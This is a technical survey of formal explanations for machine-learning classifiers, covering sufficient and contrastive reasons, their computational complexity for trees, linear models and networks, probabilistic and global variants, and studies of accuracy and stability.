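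A complete list of reasons lets a user who rejects one explanation ask for another. It also shows whether a sensitive feature such as gender appears in any reason. By duality, a feature that appears in some sufficient reason also appears in some contrastive reason, so checking one kind is enough. For a decision tree, all the contrastive reasons are easy to list. One lists the set of conflicting features for each leaf with another class, as in the tic-tac-toe table, and deletes every set that contains a smaller one. The remaining sets are the contrastive reasons. In the tic-tac-toe example, they are the bottom-right corner and the top-right corner.

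In general, the number of reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a monotone classifier with N features has more than N/2 sufficient reasons for an input, even though finding one is easy. Their diabetes cases had only about nine reasons each, counting both kinds, and running the classifier took more than 99% of the computing time.

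### Why guaranteed reasons can be too long

A single exception anywhere in the input space can make a reason need another feature. The size-driven patient's reason needs a second feature only because of combinations close to (3, 0.5, 0.5), a large tumour with the lowest possible biomarker level and irregularity, and the hospital may never see a patient like that.

Sufficient reasons can be much larger when a classifier has many features. If a classifier follows the majority of 99 yes-or-no features, every sufficient reason contains 50 of them. Marques-Silva, who argues for formal reasons, accepts that they are often too large for people to take in. The remedies are to train a classifier whose reasons are always short, to settle for less than a full guarantee, or to ignore inputs that could not occur.

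### Classifiers designed to have short reasons

Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, call a family of classifiers interpretable if there is a fixed number k such that every decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features. This also guarantees short contrastive reasons, because copying the values from a sufficient reason for any input of the other class changes the decision and alters at most k features. Short contrastive reasons don't guarantee short sufficient reasons. If the class depends on whether the number of "yes" features is even, changing any one feature changes the class, but a sufficient reason has to contain every feature.

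For two-class models with yes-or-no features, Cooper and colleagues show that every decision has a sufficient reason of at most k features exactly when each class has its own k-DNF describing its inputs. A k-DNF is a list of conditions joined by "or", each combining at most k feature values with "and". A decision tree of depth k meets this requirement because no path has more than k tests. Cooper and colleagues also prove that k^k conditions per class are always enough, however many features there are. For k = 3, 54 reasons (27 per class) would cover every decision the classifier could make.

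Their new family, nested k-DNFs, starts from a grid of feature values with k rows and k columns. Each condition uses up to k entries in total, taken from the left of one or more rows without skipping entries within a row. With k = 2, the rows could be "large tumour, irregular image" and "high biomarker, family history". One possible classifier predicts cancer if both entries in either row are true.

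A positive decision has a short reason because one true condition guarantees it. At most k features guarantee a negative decision, namely the leftmost false entry in each row that has one. Every condition fails because it includes some false entry, and it then also includes the leftmost false entry in the same row. For example, a patient with a small tumour and a low biomarker level is classified as negative whatever the image and the family history show. A decision tree needs a depth of 4 to represent this classifier.

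Cooper and colleagues compared nested k-DNFs with decision trees of depth k on 11 datasets. They trained one formula to describe class 1 and another to describe class 0, because the family does not treat the two classes alike. Averaged over the datasets, their results are:

| k | Tree accuracy | Accuracy of class 1 formula | Accuracy of class 0 formula | Leaves per tree | Conditions per class 1 formula |
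|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 84.5% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 11.6 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 87.1% | 82.8% | 84.0% | 26.8 | 7.1 |

They describe the accuracies as comparable, which is fair for k = 2 and k = 3. At k = 6 the trees are three to four percentage points more accurate on average, and on the tic-tac-toe data they reach 92%, compared with 78% and 79% for the formulas. The formulas did better on some datasets, and they were learned with a simple heuristic, so a better procedure might narrow the gap. The formulas are also shorter, but partly because a tree's size includes leaves for both classes, while a formula describes only one.

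### Probabilistic reasons

One can relax the guarantee for an existing classifier. A set S is a probabilistic reason at threshold δ if an input drawn at random from those that agree with v on S has the same class as v with probability at least δ. Setting δ to 1 gives the ordinary definition when there are finitely many inputs and each has nonzero probability.

In the tic-tac-toe example, fixing only the top-right corner leaves 16 combinations of the other squares, and 14 of them have class 1. The probability of class 1 is therefore 87.5%, so fixing one square is enough at a threshold of 85%, while a full guarantee requires fixing two.

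Unlike a full guarantee, this probability can fall when we fix more features. If we fix the centre as empty as well as fixing the top-right corner, eight combinations remain, and six of them (75%) have class 1. The tree assigns class 1 whenever X holds the centre, so fixing the centre as empty excludes eight combinations with class 1.

The deletion algorithm then no longer works in a single pass. Suppose the threshold is 85% and we test the bottom-right corner first. With the other four squares fixed, freeing it gives a probability of 50%, so it stays fixed. The same happens with the top-right corner. The algorithm then frees the other three squares and returns the two corners, even though fixing either corner alone would give 87.5%. Repeating the pass would help here, but in other cases two features can only be dropped together.

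For trees, counting the combinations that reach each leaf gives the probability quickly. But this count treats all combinations as equally likely, so a prediction that holds for 87.5% of possible combinations may hold for a very different share of the positions that occur in play.

### Restricting the inputs

Another approach keeps the guarantee but applies it only to plausible inputs. The definition of a sufficient set becomes

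∀x ∈ F: (x_i = v_i for every i in S, and x is plausible) → κ(x) = κ(v)

Considering fewer inputs can shorten a reason but never lengthen it, because a set of features that is sufficient for all inputs is also sufficient for some of them. Suppose the hospital knows that tumours larger than 2 always have an irregularity of at least 1. With size fixed at 3, the lowest margin is then +2.29, at (3, 0.5, 1), so size alone guarantees the diagnosis.

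As Marques-Silva points out, people rarely know all such constraints. It is easy to rule out elephants with wings in an animal classifier, but much harder to list every impossible combination of medical measurements. A dataset can replace the constraints: a set S of features is then sufficient if every recorded input that agrees with v on S has the same class as v. Checking this takes one pass through the data for any classifier, including a large neural network.

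Reasons found this way can contradict each other. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) gives an example from a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features. "Gives milk" is sufficient for classifying the antelope as a mammal, and "has feathers" is sufficient for classifying the crow as a bird. An animal that had feathers and gave milk would satisfy both reasons, so they cannot both guarantee the classification outside the dataset.

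For images, Canizales and colleagues also restrict the alternatives, but they use concepts such as "harbour" and "forest" as the features instead of pixels. They erase concepts from a vision model's internal representation of an image and look for a minimal set of concepts that preserves the predicted class when all the others are erased. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough. Testing a set would normally require trying every combination of the other concepts, but one run with all of them erased is enough if restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. The experiments support this assumption but do not prove it, and each result applies only to edited versions of one image.

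### Which properties an explanation method can combine

Amgoud and colleagues show that the contradiction between the antelope and the crow is an instance of a general problem. No method that explains decisions from a dataset can have all four of these properties:

- Feasibility: a reason consists of the input's own feature values.
- Success: every input in the dataset has at least one reason.
- Irreducibility: without any one of its features, a reason would also fit a recorded input of another class.
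- Coherence: no possible input satisfies reasons for two different classes.

A dataset with four people and three yes-or-no features is enough to prove it:

| Person | a | b | c | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Healthy |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ill |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Ill |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Healthy |

A reason for person 1 must not fit anyone who is ill, because that ill person would then satisfy both this reason and their own, which coherence forbids. Person 3 is ill and agrees with person 1 on a and c, so the reason must include "b is no". That value excludes both ill people, so irreducibility rules out including any others. By the same argument, applied to person 4, the reason for person 2 must be exactly "a is yes". But someone for whom a is yes and b is no would satisfy both reasons, which breaks coherence.

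Giving up irreducibility restores coherence, but it can make the reasons useless. One method that Amgoud and colleagues study keeps only reasons that conflict with no reason for another class. With this method, the shortest version of one reason for the antelope contains 14 of the 16 features, including not being venomous and having a tail. Another method trains a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on the whole dataset and explains the tree across the entire input space. For the zoo data, the tree splits on milk first, so the reason for the crow has to include "gives no milk" and no longer conflicts with the antelope's. However, these guarantees apply to the tree, and the original classifier may classify a new animal differently.

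Similar conflicts arise among axioms for counterfactual explanations. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) formulate nine axioms and identify seven combinations that no method can satisfy. Their example is a classifier that recommends an outing for a friend: the beach on hot days; the mountains on mild days if the friend likes climbing, or on freezing days if the friend likes skiing; and the cinema otherwise.

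The classifier chooses the cinema for a freezing day and a friend who likes reading. No explanation made of these values meets the requirement that any change to exactly those values alters the decision. Changing reading to skiing leads to the mountains, but changing it to climbing still leads to the cinema. Changing the weather to hot leads to the beach, but changing it to mild still leads to the cinema. Changing both values, to a mild day and skiing, also leads to the cinema. The activity alone is a contrastive reason, because a contrastive reason only requires that some change alters the decision.

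A method also cannot always give all inputs in a class the same non-empty explanation if each explanation must use only that input's own values. For example, the classifier chooses the mountains for both a climber on a mild day and a skier on a freezing day, but these two inputs have no value in common.

Amgoud and Cooper derive five types of counterfactual explanation from their axioms, and find that nearly all existing methods produce only one of them, which lists new feature values that change the decision if everything else stays the same. Such an explanation always exists when the classifier uses at least two classes, because the new values can come from any input with another class. A stronger type lists new values that exclude the old decision whatever the other features are. In the cinema example, "if the day were hot" is an explanation of this type, but some decisions have none.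 A loan applicant told that an income of 40,000 would have been enough has usually received the weaker type, which may no longer hold if their debts have also changed by the time they reapply.

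## Choosing a model family by what can be computed exactly

The cost of an exact answer depends on both the model and the question. Complexity classes sort questions by that cost:

- **P** contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. "Can changing at most three features alter this patient's label?" is one, because an altered record with a different label proves the answer.
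- **coNP** is the mirror image, in which every "no" has such a proof. "Do these features guarantee the label?" belongs here, because one exception settles it.
- **The second level of the polynomial hierarchy** contains questions such as "Is there a set of at most three features that guarantees the label?" Even if someone supplies the right three features, checking them means ruling out every possible exception.
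- **#P** contains counting problems, such as how many of the possible patients with a large tumour the model would diagnose with cancer.

A question is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every question in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The other classes have hard and complete problems in the same sense.

### The families side by side

In this table, "easy" means polynomial time and "hard" means NP-hard, coNP-hard or worse.

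| Family | Effect of a feature | Decision boundary | Checking that given features guarantee the label | Finding the fewest features that guarantee it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | One weight | A flat surface | Easy | Easy |
| Additive model with splines | One exact curve | An exact equation | Easy | Easy |
| Additive model with deep networks as curves | A curve plotted from samples | An exact equation | Hard | Hard |
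| Signomial score, one term | A constant elasticity | Flat in the logarithms | Easy | Easy |
| Signomial score, many terms | A formula that varies with the input | An equation to solve numerically | Hard, but easy if monotone | Hard |
| Decision tree | Exact steps | Walls of boxes | Easy | NP-complete |
| Decision set | Conditions in the rules | Walls of boxes | Hard | Hard |
| Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | No general formula | Flat pieces | Easy | Hard |
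| Tree ensemble | Exact steps, often too many to read | Walls of boxes, often too many to list | coNP-complete | Second level |
| ReLU network | An exact slope at each input, a solver for the overall direction | Flat pieces, often too many to list | coNP-complete | Second level |

The entries for signomials follow from their algebraic form. Taking the logarithm of a one-term score gives a linear function of the features' logarithms, so the linear model's algorithms apply. In general, finding the lowest value of a signomial over a box is NP-hard, because it is NP-hard for polynomials and every polynomial with positive inputs is a signomial. A decision set is easy to read, but guaranteeing the class that its rules describe requires proving that every completion satisfies at least one rule.

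Model families rank differently by how hard it is to compute attributions than by how hard it is to check sufficient reasons. For example, exact Shapley values for the score of a sum of trees can be computed in polynomial time, but checking a sufficient reason for the same model is hard.

### Linear models, trees and networks

Barceló and colleagues compared three model families with yes-or-no features: linear models, ReLU networks and a generalisation of decision trees in which branches can merge.

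| Question | Trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of features whose change alters the label? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these features guarantee the label? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | NP-complete | P | Second level, complete |
| How many completions have a given label? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

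Networks are never easier than the other two families, which agrees with common opinion. The proof for the first question translates a known hard problem, vertex cover, into a network. Suppose a museum wants cameras at as few junctions as possible, with a camera at one end or the other of every corridor. Give the network one feature per junction, which is 1 if the junction has a camera. For a corridor between junctions u and v, a hidden unit computes

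ReLU(1 − x_u − x_v)

Each corridor's unit outputs 1 if neither end has a camera and 0 otherwise. The network predicts "covered" if the outputs sum to zero. For a museum with no cameras, the smallest change that alters the prediction is to add the smallest set of cameras that covers every corridor. A fast algorithm for finding the smallest input change that alters a network's prediction would therefore solve vertex cover quickly.

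A linear model cannot represent the museum, because each camera would have to add the same amount to the score wherever the other cameras were. That restriction makes it easy to find the smallest change that flips a prediction. One can rank the features by how far each can push the score towards the other class, then change them in that order until the prediction flips.

The museum example also explains the nearest-neighbour row of the table. Suppose the classifier stores one "uncovered" example with no cameras and, for each corridor, one "covered" example with cameras at both ends. If ties go to "uncovered", the empty museum keeps its label exactly when the fixed features include an end of every corridor, so the smallest sufficient reason is again a vertex cover.

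### Where the simple ranking fails

Finding a shortest sufficient reason for a decision tree's prediction is NP-complete, even though trees are often considered the easiest models to explain. The deletion algorithm quickly finds a sufficient set of features that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed, but a smaller sufficient set with other features may exist. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is hard by reducing a problem about covering the nodes of a directed graph to it.

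This matters less for small trees. If a tree has depth 6, the features on an input's path form a sufficient set of at most six. With 20 features there are only 21,699 non-empty sets of five or fewer, so a computer can try them all.

Linear models have the opposite weakness: their shortest reasons are easy to find, but counting completions is #P-complete. The difficulty comes from precise weights. Suppose a screening rule gives 2 points each for a large tumour and a high biomarker level, and 1 point each for an irregular image and a family history. It predicts cancer at 4 points. One can process the features one by one and record only how many combinations reach each total:

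| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Six of the 16 combinations reach 4 points. Thirty features worth up to 10 points each have over a billion combinations but at most 301 different totals. Rounding the weights of a linear model to small whole numbers can therefore make exact counting practical, although the rounded model may classify some people differently. Barceló and colleagues also show that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count for a linear model as closely as one likes, but that under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for neural networks.

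Additive models also vary in how hard they are to explain exactly. Freeing the features with the smallest possible losses first still gives a shortest sufficient reason, as it does for linear models, but calculating those losses requires the lowest and highest values of every shape function. Bassan and colleagues show that the difficulty of finding these extremes depends on the shape functions and on the values the features can take. If each feature has only a few possible values, one can try them all. For a cubic spline, one can solve for the turning points of each piece. A deep network with a single input is harder, because each layer can double the number of rises and falls in the curve, so ten layers can produce over a thousand.

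Bassan and colleagues also classify additive models built from boosted trees, such as explainable boosting machines, as hard when features are continuous. Ordinary models of this kind cannot be hard unless P = NP. If every test compares a single feature with a threshold, the sum of the trees is a step function that can jump only at those thresholds. Trying one value from each step finds its minimum and maximum in polynomial time. The hardness result must therefore rely on more general trees.

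For models whose shape functions are neural networks, Bassan and colleagues suggest dividing each feature into a few bands before training. This makes sufficient and contrastive reasons easy to compute, but the model can no longer distinguish two patients whose values fall in the same band for every feature.

### Reasons that hold for every input

A doctor may want to know which measurements the classifier needs at all, and not only which ones settled one patient's diagnosis. A global sufficient reason is a set S that is sufficient for every input x, whatever values another input z supplies for the remaining features:

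∀x, z ∈ F: κ(x_S; z_rest) = κ(x)

A set S is a global contrastive reason if every input has some change to the features in S alone that alters its class:

∀x ∈ F, ∃z ∈ F: κ(z_S; x_rest) ≠ κ(x)

The hospital rule diagnoses cancer if the tumour is large, or if the biomarker is high and the image irregular. The only global sufficient reason contains all three features, because changing any one of them alone changes the diagnosis for some patient. Tumour size and biomarker together form a global contrastive reason. Making the tumour large turns any negative diagnosis positive, and making the tumour small and the biomarker low turns any positive diagnosis negative.

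Bassan and colleagues prove that a classifier has only one minimal global sufficient reason. Suppose S and T are both globally sufficient. Any change to features outside their overlap can be made in two steps, first changing the features outside S and then the remaining ones, which lie outside T. Neither step changes the class, so the overlap is also sufficient. The minimal set therefore consists of exactly the features that can change the class of at least one input, and each feature can be tested separately.

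There is no such shortcut for explaining a single prediction. Under the majority rule over 99 yes/no features, an input with "yes" for all of them has about 5 × 10²⁸ minimal reasons, because any 50 features form one.

| Question | Trees, one input | Trees, all inputs | Linear, one input | Linear, all inputs | Networks, one input | Networks, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
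| What is the smallest sufficient set? | NP-complete | P | P | coNP-complete | Second level | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature in no minimal reason? | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Second level | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature in every sufficient reason? | P | P | P | P | P | coNP-complete |

For a tree, a set of features is globally sufficient if every two leaves with different labels conflict on at least one feature in the set. A tree with 1,000 leaves has fewer than 500,000 pairs to check. For a network, one verifier call per feature is enough to find the smallest globally sufficient set. Each call may be slow, but the number of calls grows linearly with the number of features rather than exponentially.

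Linear models become harder to analyse because a feature with a nonzero weight may never change a prediction. Suppose a large tumour and a high biomarker are worth 4 points each, an irregular image is worth 1, and the model predicts cancer at 8 points. The other two features can total only 0, 4 or 8, so the extra point never decides a diagnosis. It would if the other features could total exactly 7. Checking whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. This check is unnecessary for one patient, because the patient's own values show how much each feature contributes.

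This difficulty disappears when the features are continuous and the curves are splines. If an additive model predicts each class for some inputs, any feature whose curve is not flat can change the predicted class, because the other features can bring the score close enough to the threshold. Checking whether a curve is flat is easy.

Other global questions are easy for linear models even with yes-or-no features. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) studies conditions that every input of a class must satisfy. In the points model, a patient without a large tumour can reach at most 5 points, so a large tumour is necessary for a cancer diagnosis. The same test could reveal that a lender's model never approves a woman. The paper also allows conditions such as "these two features have the same value". Finding the most specific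 combination of such conditions takes polynomial time for linear models and decision diagrams. For networks, even checking one condition is coNP-complete.

### Global reasons that allow exceptions

A global sufficient reason must include every feature that ever matters, which may be all of them. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes this requirement. It accepts a set of features S if its agreement reaches a chosen threshold, where agreement is the probability that an input drawn at random and a second one drawn to match it on S have the same class.

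The tic-tac-toe tree from the discussion of probabilistic reasons shows how averaging over inputs helps. The tree assigns class 1 if X holds the centre, or if X holds at least one corner on each diagonal. In one position, fixing the empty centre as well as the top-right corner made the class less certain, but on average over all 32 combinations, adding the centre raises the agreement from 67.6% to 78.9%.

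Adding a feature to S never lowers agreement, a property called monotonicity. Fixing S sorts the inputs into groups, and if a share p of a group has class 1, two random members agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Because this function is convex, splitting a group into smaller ones cannot lower the average agreement.

A greedy algorithm can therefore start with every feature and repeatedly drop the one whose loss costs least, as long as the agreement stays at or above the threshold. Once no single feature can go, monotonicity ensures that no group of features can go either, so the set is minimal. Another version starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the feature that helps most:

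| Squares fixed | Agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 65.8% |
| Centre | 75.4% |
| Centre and one corner | 78.9% |
| Centre and two opposite corners | 85.9% |

At a threshold of 85%, both versions need three squares, but the stopping rules that Bassan and colleagues print give different answers. Their downward loop stops as soon as there is at least one feature whose removal would break the threshold. Removing the centre from the full set would lower the agreement to 78.1%, so the loop returns all five squares. Their upward loop stops just before adding the feature that would reach the threshold, so it returns the centre and one corner. The loops work if the downward loop continues while at least one feature can be removed without breaking the threshold, and the upward loop continues until the current set reaches the threshold.

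The first corner adds 3.5 percentage points and the second adds 7. When the features are independent, agreement is supermodular, which means that a feature's contribution never shrinks as the set grows. For contrastive reasons, the corresponding quantity is the probability that the class changes when the features in S are redrawn. This probability is submodular, so a feature's contribution never grows as the set grows. For submodular functions, the upward algorithm finds a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest. For supermodular functions, the bound is weaker and depends on how sharply contributions grow.

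The downward algorithm runs in polynomial time for a decision tree with independent features. It also runs in polynomial time for any model with fast predictions, including a large network, if a fixed dataset replaces the distribution of inputs. The corresponding problem for one input is NP-hard in both settings. With a dataset, however, a single feature can appear to determine every prediction because no two records share its value, as when every patient has a slightly different biomarker reading.

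The size guarantee is narrower still, because it assumes both a fixed dataset and independent features. Ten independent yes-or-no features produce all 1,024 combinations of values, so the dataset needs at least that many distinct records. But ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so a computer could find the smallest exactly by trying every one.

### Learning a global reason by querying the model

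In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) fix a number k and look for the set of k features with the highest agreement across all possible inputs, rather than across a dataset. Their method needs only the model's outputs on chosen inputs, but it assumes two classes and independent features with finitely many values.

They label the classes −1 and +1 and write the classifier as a sum of pieces, each belonging to one set of features, much as a purified functional ANOVA does. The energy of a piece is its average square, and all the energies add up to 1. If W is the total energy of the pieces that use only features in K, then

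agreement of K = (1 + W) / 2

For the tic-tac-toe tree with no squares fixed, only the constant piece contributes to W. The average label is 0.5625, so W is 0.316 and the agreement is 65.8%, as before. The algorithm estimates the pieces with large energy, discards features that contribute little to them, and tries every set of up to k remaining features. With a chosen probability, the agreement it achieves is within ε of the best possible. The running time is polynomial in the number of features but grows exponentially with k.

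Greedy selection can fail badly when features matter only in combination. Koriche and Bounia built a classifier in which one decoy feature helps on its own, while the others help only once all of them are fixed. With three or more features allowed, the greedy method stopped at 25% disagreement in 28 of 30 runs, while the new method found the perfect set every time.

The difference was much smaller for networks trained on nine real datasets. The new method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, and the greedy method found it in 211. The greedy method's worst result was 1.8 percentage points from the best. The greedy method took a fraction of a second, while the new method took 4 to 41 minutes for sets of five features on the five datasets reported in detail.

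The formal guarantee also requires many queries. For 16 yes-or-no features, sets of three, ε = 0.35 and 90% confidence, the formulas in the proof require about 160 billion. Only 65,536 different inputs exist, so evaluating the model on all of them would take far fewer queries. Koriche and Bounia used a hundredth of the required sample size without losing accuracy in their tests. With about 60 features, where listing the inputs is impossible, runs took several hours and no feature passed the filter. The method is the better choice when strong interactions are likely, but the greedy one is a sensible first attempt.

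### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

All these hardness results depend on unproved assumptions. The NP-hardness results rule out polynomial-time algorithms unless P = NP, which is still an open question. Some other lower bounds in computer science rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes exponential time in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026), as its title indicates, rejects this hypothesis.

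In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that counts the solutions of such formulas in subexponential time. Any claim that relied on the hypothesis to show that finding an explanation must take exponential time is now unsupported. The NP-hardness results still hold, because subexponential time can grow faster than every polynomial.

The new algorithm does not yet make explanations faster to compute. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it does no better than exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula that large.

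The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does weaken the case for one result about depth. Barceló and colleagues prove that, for networks whose weights have few digits, finding the smallest change that alters a label is harder with 36 layers than with 6. The proof assumes that problems get harder at each level of the W(Maj)-hierarchy, a series of complexity classes. The hypothesis was a standard reason for believing that problems in closely related classes are hard, so this assumption now has less support, although the refutation does not show that the levels collapse.

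### The price in accuracy

Easy explanations don't make up for a model making many more mistakes. Lumadjeng and colleagues compared ECSEL, limited to three terms per class, against logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost, support vector machines and neural networks on 11 datasets. They also trained small networks with one to three hidden units per class, to match ECSEL's structure. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's members that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. The last column shows the better of two small networks, one trained on the original features and one on their logarithms.

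| Dataset | ECSEL | Best of the five standard models | Difference | Better small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 96.67 | 100.00 | −3.33 | 96.67 |
| Wheat seeds | 97.62 | 92.77 | +4.85 | 92.77 |
| Heart disease | 83.61 | 81.54 | +2.07 | 83.44 |
| Liver disease | 74.39 | 63.03 | +11.36 | 60.33 |
| Blood donation | 77.95 | 78.81 | −0.86 | 78.63 |
| Contraceptive choice | 55.94 | 59.14 | −3.20 | 54.73 |
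| COMPAS reoffending | 68.36 | 68.08 | +0.28 | 67.94 |
| Credit card default | 79.34 | 79.43 | −0.09 | 76.14 |
| Skin pixels | 99.25 | 99.96 | −0.71 | 99.88 |
| Mammography | 98.57 | 98.61 | −0.04 | 96.61 |
| Loan default | 99.21 | 99.50 | −0.29 | 99.12 |

ECSEL has the highest score on four datasets and is within one point of the best on five more. Lumadjeng and colleagues name skin pixels and mammography as the two exceptions, but their results show larger gaps for iris flowers and contraceptive choice. They also write that ECSEL beats the small networks in accuracy and F1 on 10 of the 11 datasets, but it beats both networks on both measures on only seven.

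Several of the differences are only one or two test examples. ECSEL trails by one flower out of 30 on iris, and leads by one patient out of 61 on heart disease and two seeds out of 42 on wheat seeds. But in cross-validation, which averages over five splits of the training data, logistic regression scored higher than ECSEL on wheat seeds, 96.4 to 94.7.

The liver result is more convincing, because ECSEL also led XGBoost there in cross-validation, by 69.4 to 61.9. Most people in that dataset have liver disease, and XGBoost labelled nearly everyone as ill. It correctly classified 2 of the 33 healthy people in the test set, while ECSEL correctly classified 14. A different decision threshold might have narrowed this gap, since F1 depends on the threshold as well as the model.

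The small networks are a weak baseline on at least one dataset. On credit card default, the network with the original features had an accuracy of only 22%, far below that of a model that always predicts the majority class. Lumadjeng and colleagues suspect that its few ReLU units became permanently inactive during training. This result is evidence that signomials are easier to train at this size, but it doesn't show that they represent the data better.

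On these datasets, using a short formula usually lowers F1 by less than a point, and sometimes not at all. But the benchmark includes no additive model or single decision tree, so the results don't establish whether ECSEL is more accurate than a spline model, whose shortest reasons are easier to compute. It also leaves out tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables that can make predictions for a new table without the usual training. The loss in F1 relative to the strongest current models could therefore be larger.

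### Approximating an accurate model with a small tree

Someone who already has an accurate network could try to replace it with a shallow decision tree that gives nearly the same labels. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study when such a tree exists. They fix the classifier and the kinds of test that the tree may use, such as comparisons with a straight line. If the family of tests is simple enough in a technical sense (finite VC dimension), exactly one of three things is true:

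- For some distribution of inputs, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the classifier.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close for every distribution, but no function of the desired accuracy limits how deep they must be.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every desired accuracy.

A classifier that labels points by whether they lie inside a circle illustrates all three. If every test uses the same coordinate, the tree cannot separate points that differ only in the other. Tests with arbitrary straight lines can approximate the circle, but the tree needs more lines as the inputs get closer to the circle's edge. If no inputs fall in a thin ring just outside the circle, a polygon with a fixed number of sides separates the classes perfectly.

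A small tree is therefore most likely to work when few real inputs lie near the decision boundary. The theorem does not provide a way to find the tree or a bound on the search time. A tree of the fixed depth may still be too deep to read.

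## Testing whether the analysis is stable, verifiable and understood

A proof about a classifier applies only to that one trained model. If a hospital retrained its model on next year's patients, tumour size could get a very different exponent, even if the new model were just as accurate. Patients who receive an explanation without the formula have no proof that it matches the model and must trust the hospital. A doctor can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct statement. Retraining the model can reveal the first problem, outside audits of its explanations can reveal the second, and experiments with people can reveal the third.

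### Retraining the model

The basic test is to resample the dataset with replacement many times, retrain the model on each sample, and compare the exponents, curves or rules across the runs. Changing only the random seed shows how much of the variation comes from the training procedure. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) describes such a test with 100 seeds. The curves of neural additive models were similar for most features but diverged at feature values with little data.

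An explanation can fail this test even when the predictions barely change, because exponents can shift between correlated features, such as PageValues and its ratio to the exit rate. If irregularity were always close to the square root of tumour size, one run could produce the size term 0.7 · x₁^1.6 · x₃^0.8 and the next 0.7 · x₁^1.2 · x₃^1.6. The two terms would have nearly the same value for every such patient. But if a tumour doubled in size while irregularity stayed the same, the first term would grow by a factor of 3.0 and the second by a factor of 2.3.

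Lumadjeng and colleagues leave ECSEL's stability with correlated features to future work. They ran it with five random seeds on equations with known answers and very little noise, and it recovered the right equation in 96% of runs on average. When it recovered the wrong equation, it usually still fitted the data almost perfectly, so a good fit does not show that the exponents are right. Data on patients or shoppers are much noisier, and exponents fitted to them probably vary more.

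For additive models built from boosted trees, *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) examines how much a prediction would change if someone collected a new dataset and retrained the model. The approach draws on a proof that a randomised form of boosting converges to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of uncertain functions. The resulting error bands are useful, but they describe only one training method, and a different method could find an equally accurate model outside them.

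Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared several ways of training additive models on ten datasets, with five runs each. The most accurate methods had similar accuracy but learned different curves. On the COMPAS reoffending data, one boosted model showed almost no effect of race, while a spline model showed a strong one. The boosted model used the most informative feature at each step, so it could express an effect of race through correlated features.

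Such a model can also do worse for small groups. On census income data, its loss was 5% higher overall than that of a boosted model that used the features in turn, but 19% higher for the 271 people in the smallest racial category. ECSEL's penalty on exponents also favours formulas with few features, so an exponent of zero is weak evidence that a feature is unrelated to the outcome.

### Comparing near-optimal models

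The more demanding test is to examine the Rashomon set, which is every model in a family whose loss is close to the lowest possible. With a tolerance of 5%, the set contains every model whose loss is at most 1.05 times the minimum. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the questions of how many models such a set contains, how much their predictions differ, and how much they differ in the features they use. The last two questions are separate because models can agree on every patient's label and still rely on different measurements.

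Retraining finds only some of the near-optimal models. In a small regression problem in *CASHomon Sets* (2026), changing the settings of a standard training method reached only part of the near-optimal set. For a few model families, researchers can calculate the set or approximate it well.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, do this for additive models whose curves are step functions. Near the best weights ω*, the loss is approximately

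L(ω) ≈ L(ω*) + ½ (ω − ω*)ᵀ H (ω − ω*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The weights with a loss below a chosen limit therefore fill a region close to an ellipsoid. Starting from this approximation, Zhong and colleagues fit the largest ellipsoid they can inside the true set. They then search it for the lowest and highest importance of each feature, defined as the average absolute height of its curve. If the lowest value is large, every good model relies on the feature. If the highest value is small, none does.

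A long, thin ellipsoid is a sign of correlated features. For example, the loss for two weights might exceed its minimum by 50(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + 0.5(w₁ − w₂)². If we allow an excess of up to 0.5, the sum of the weights can vary only from 1.9 to 2.1, but each weight can vary from about 0.5 to 1.5. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) describes the same pattern in housing data, where the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8. The data determine the sum of these two features' curves well, but not the individual curves.

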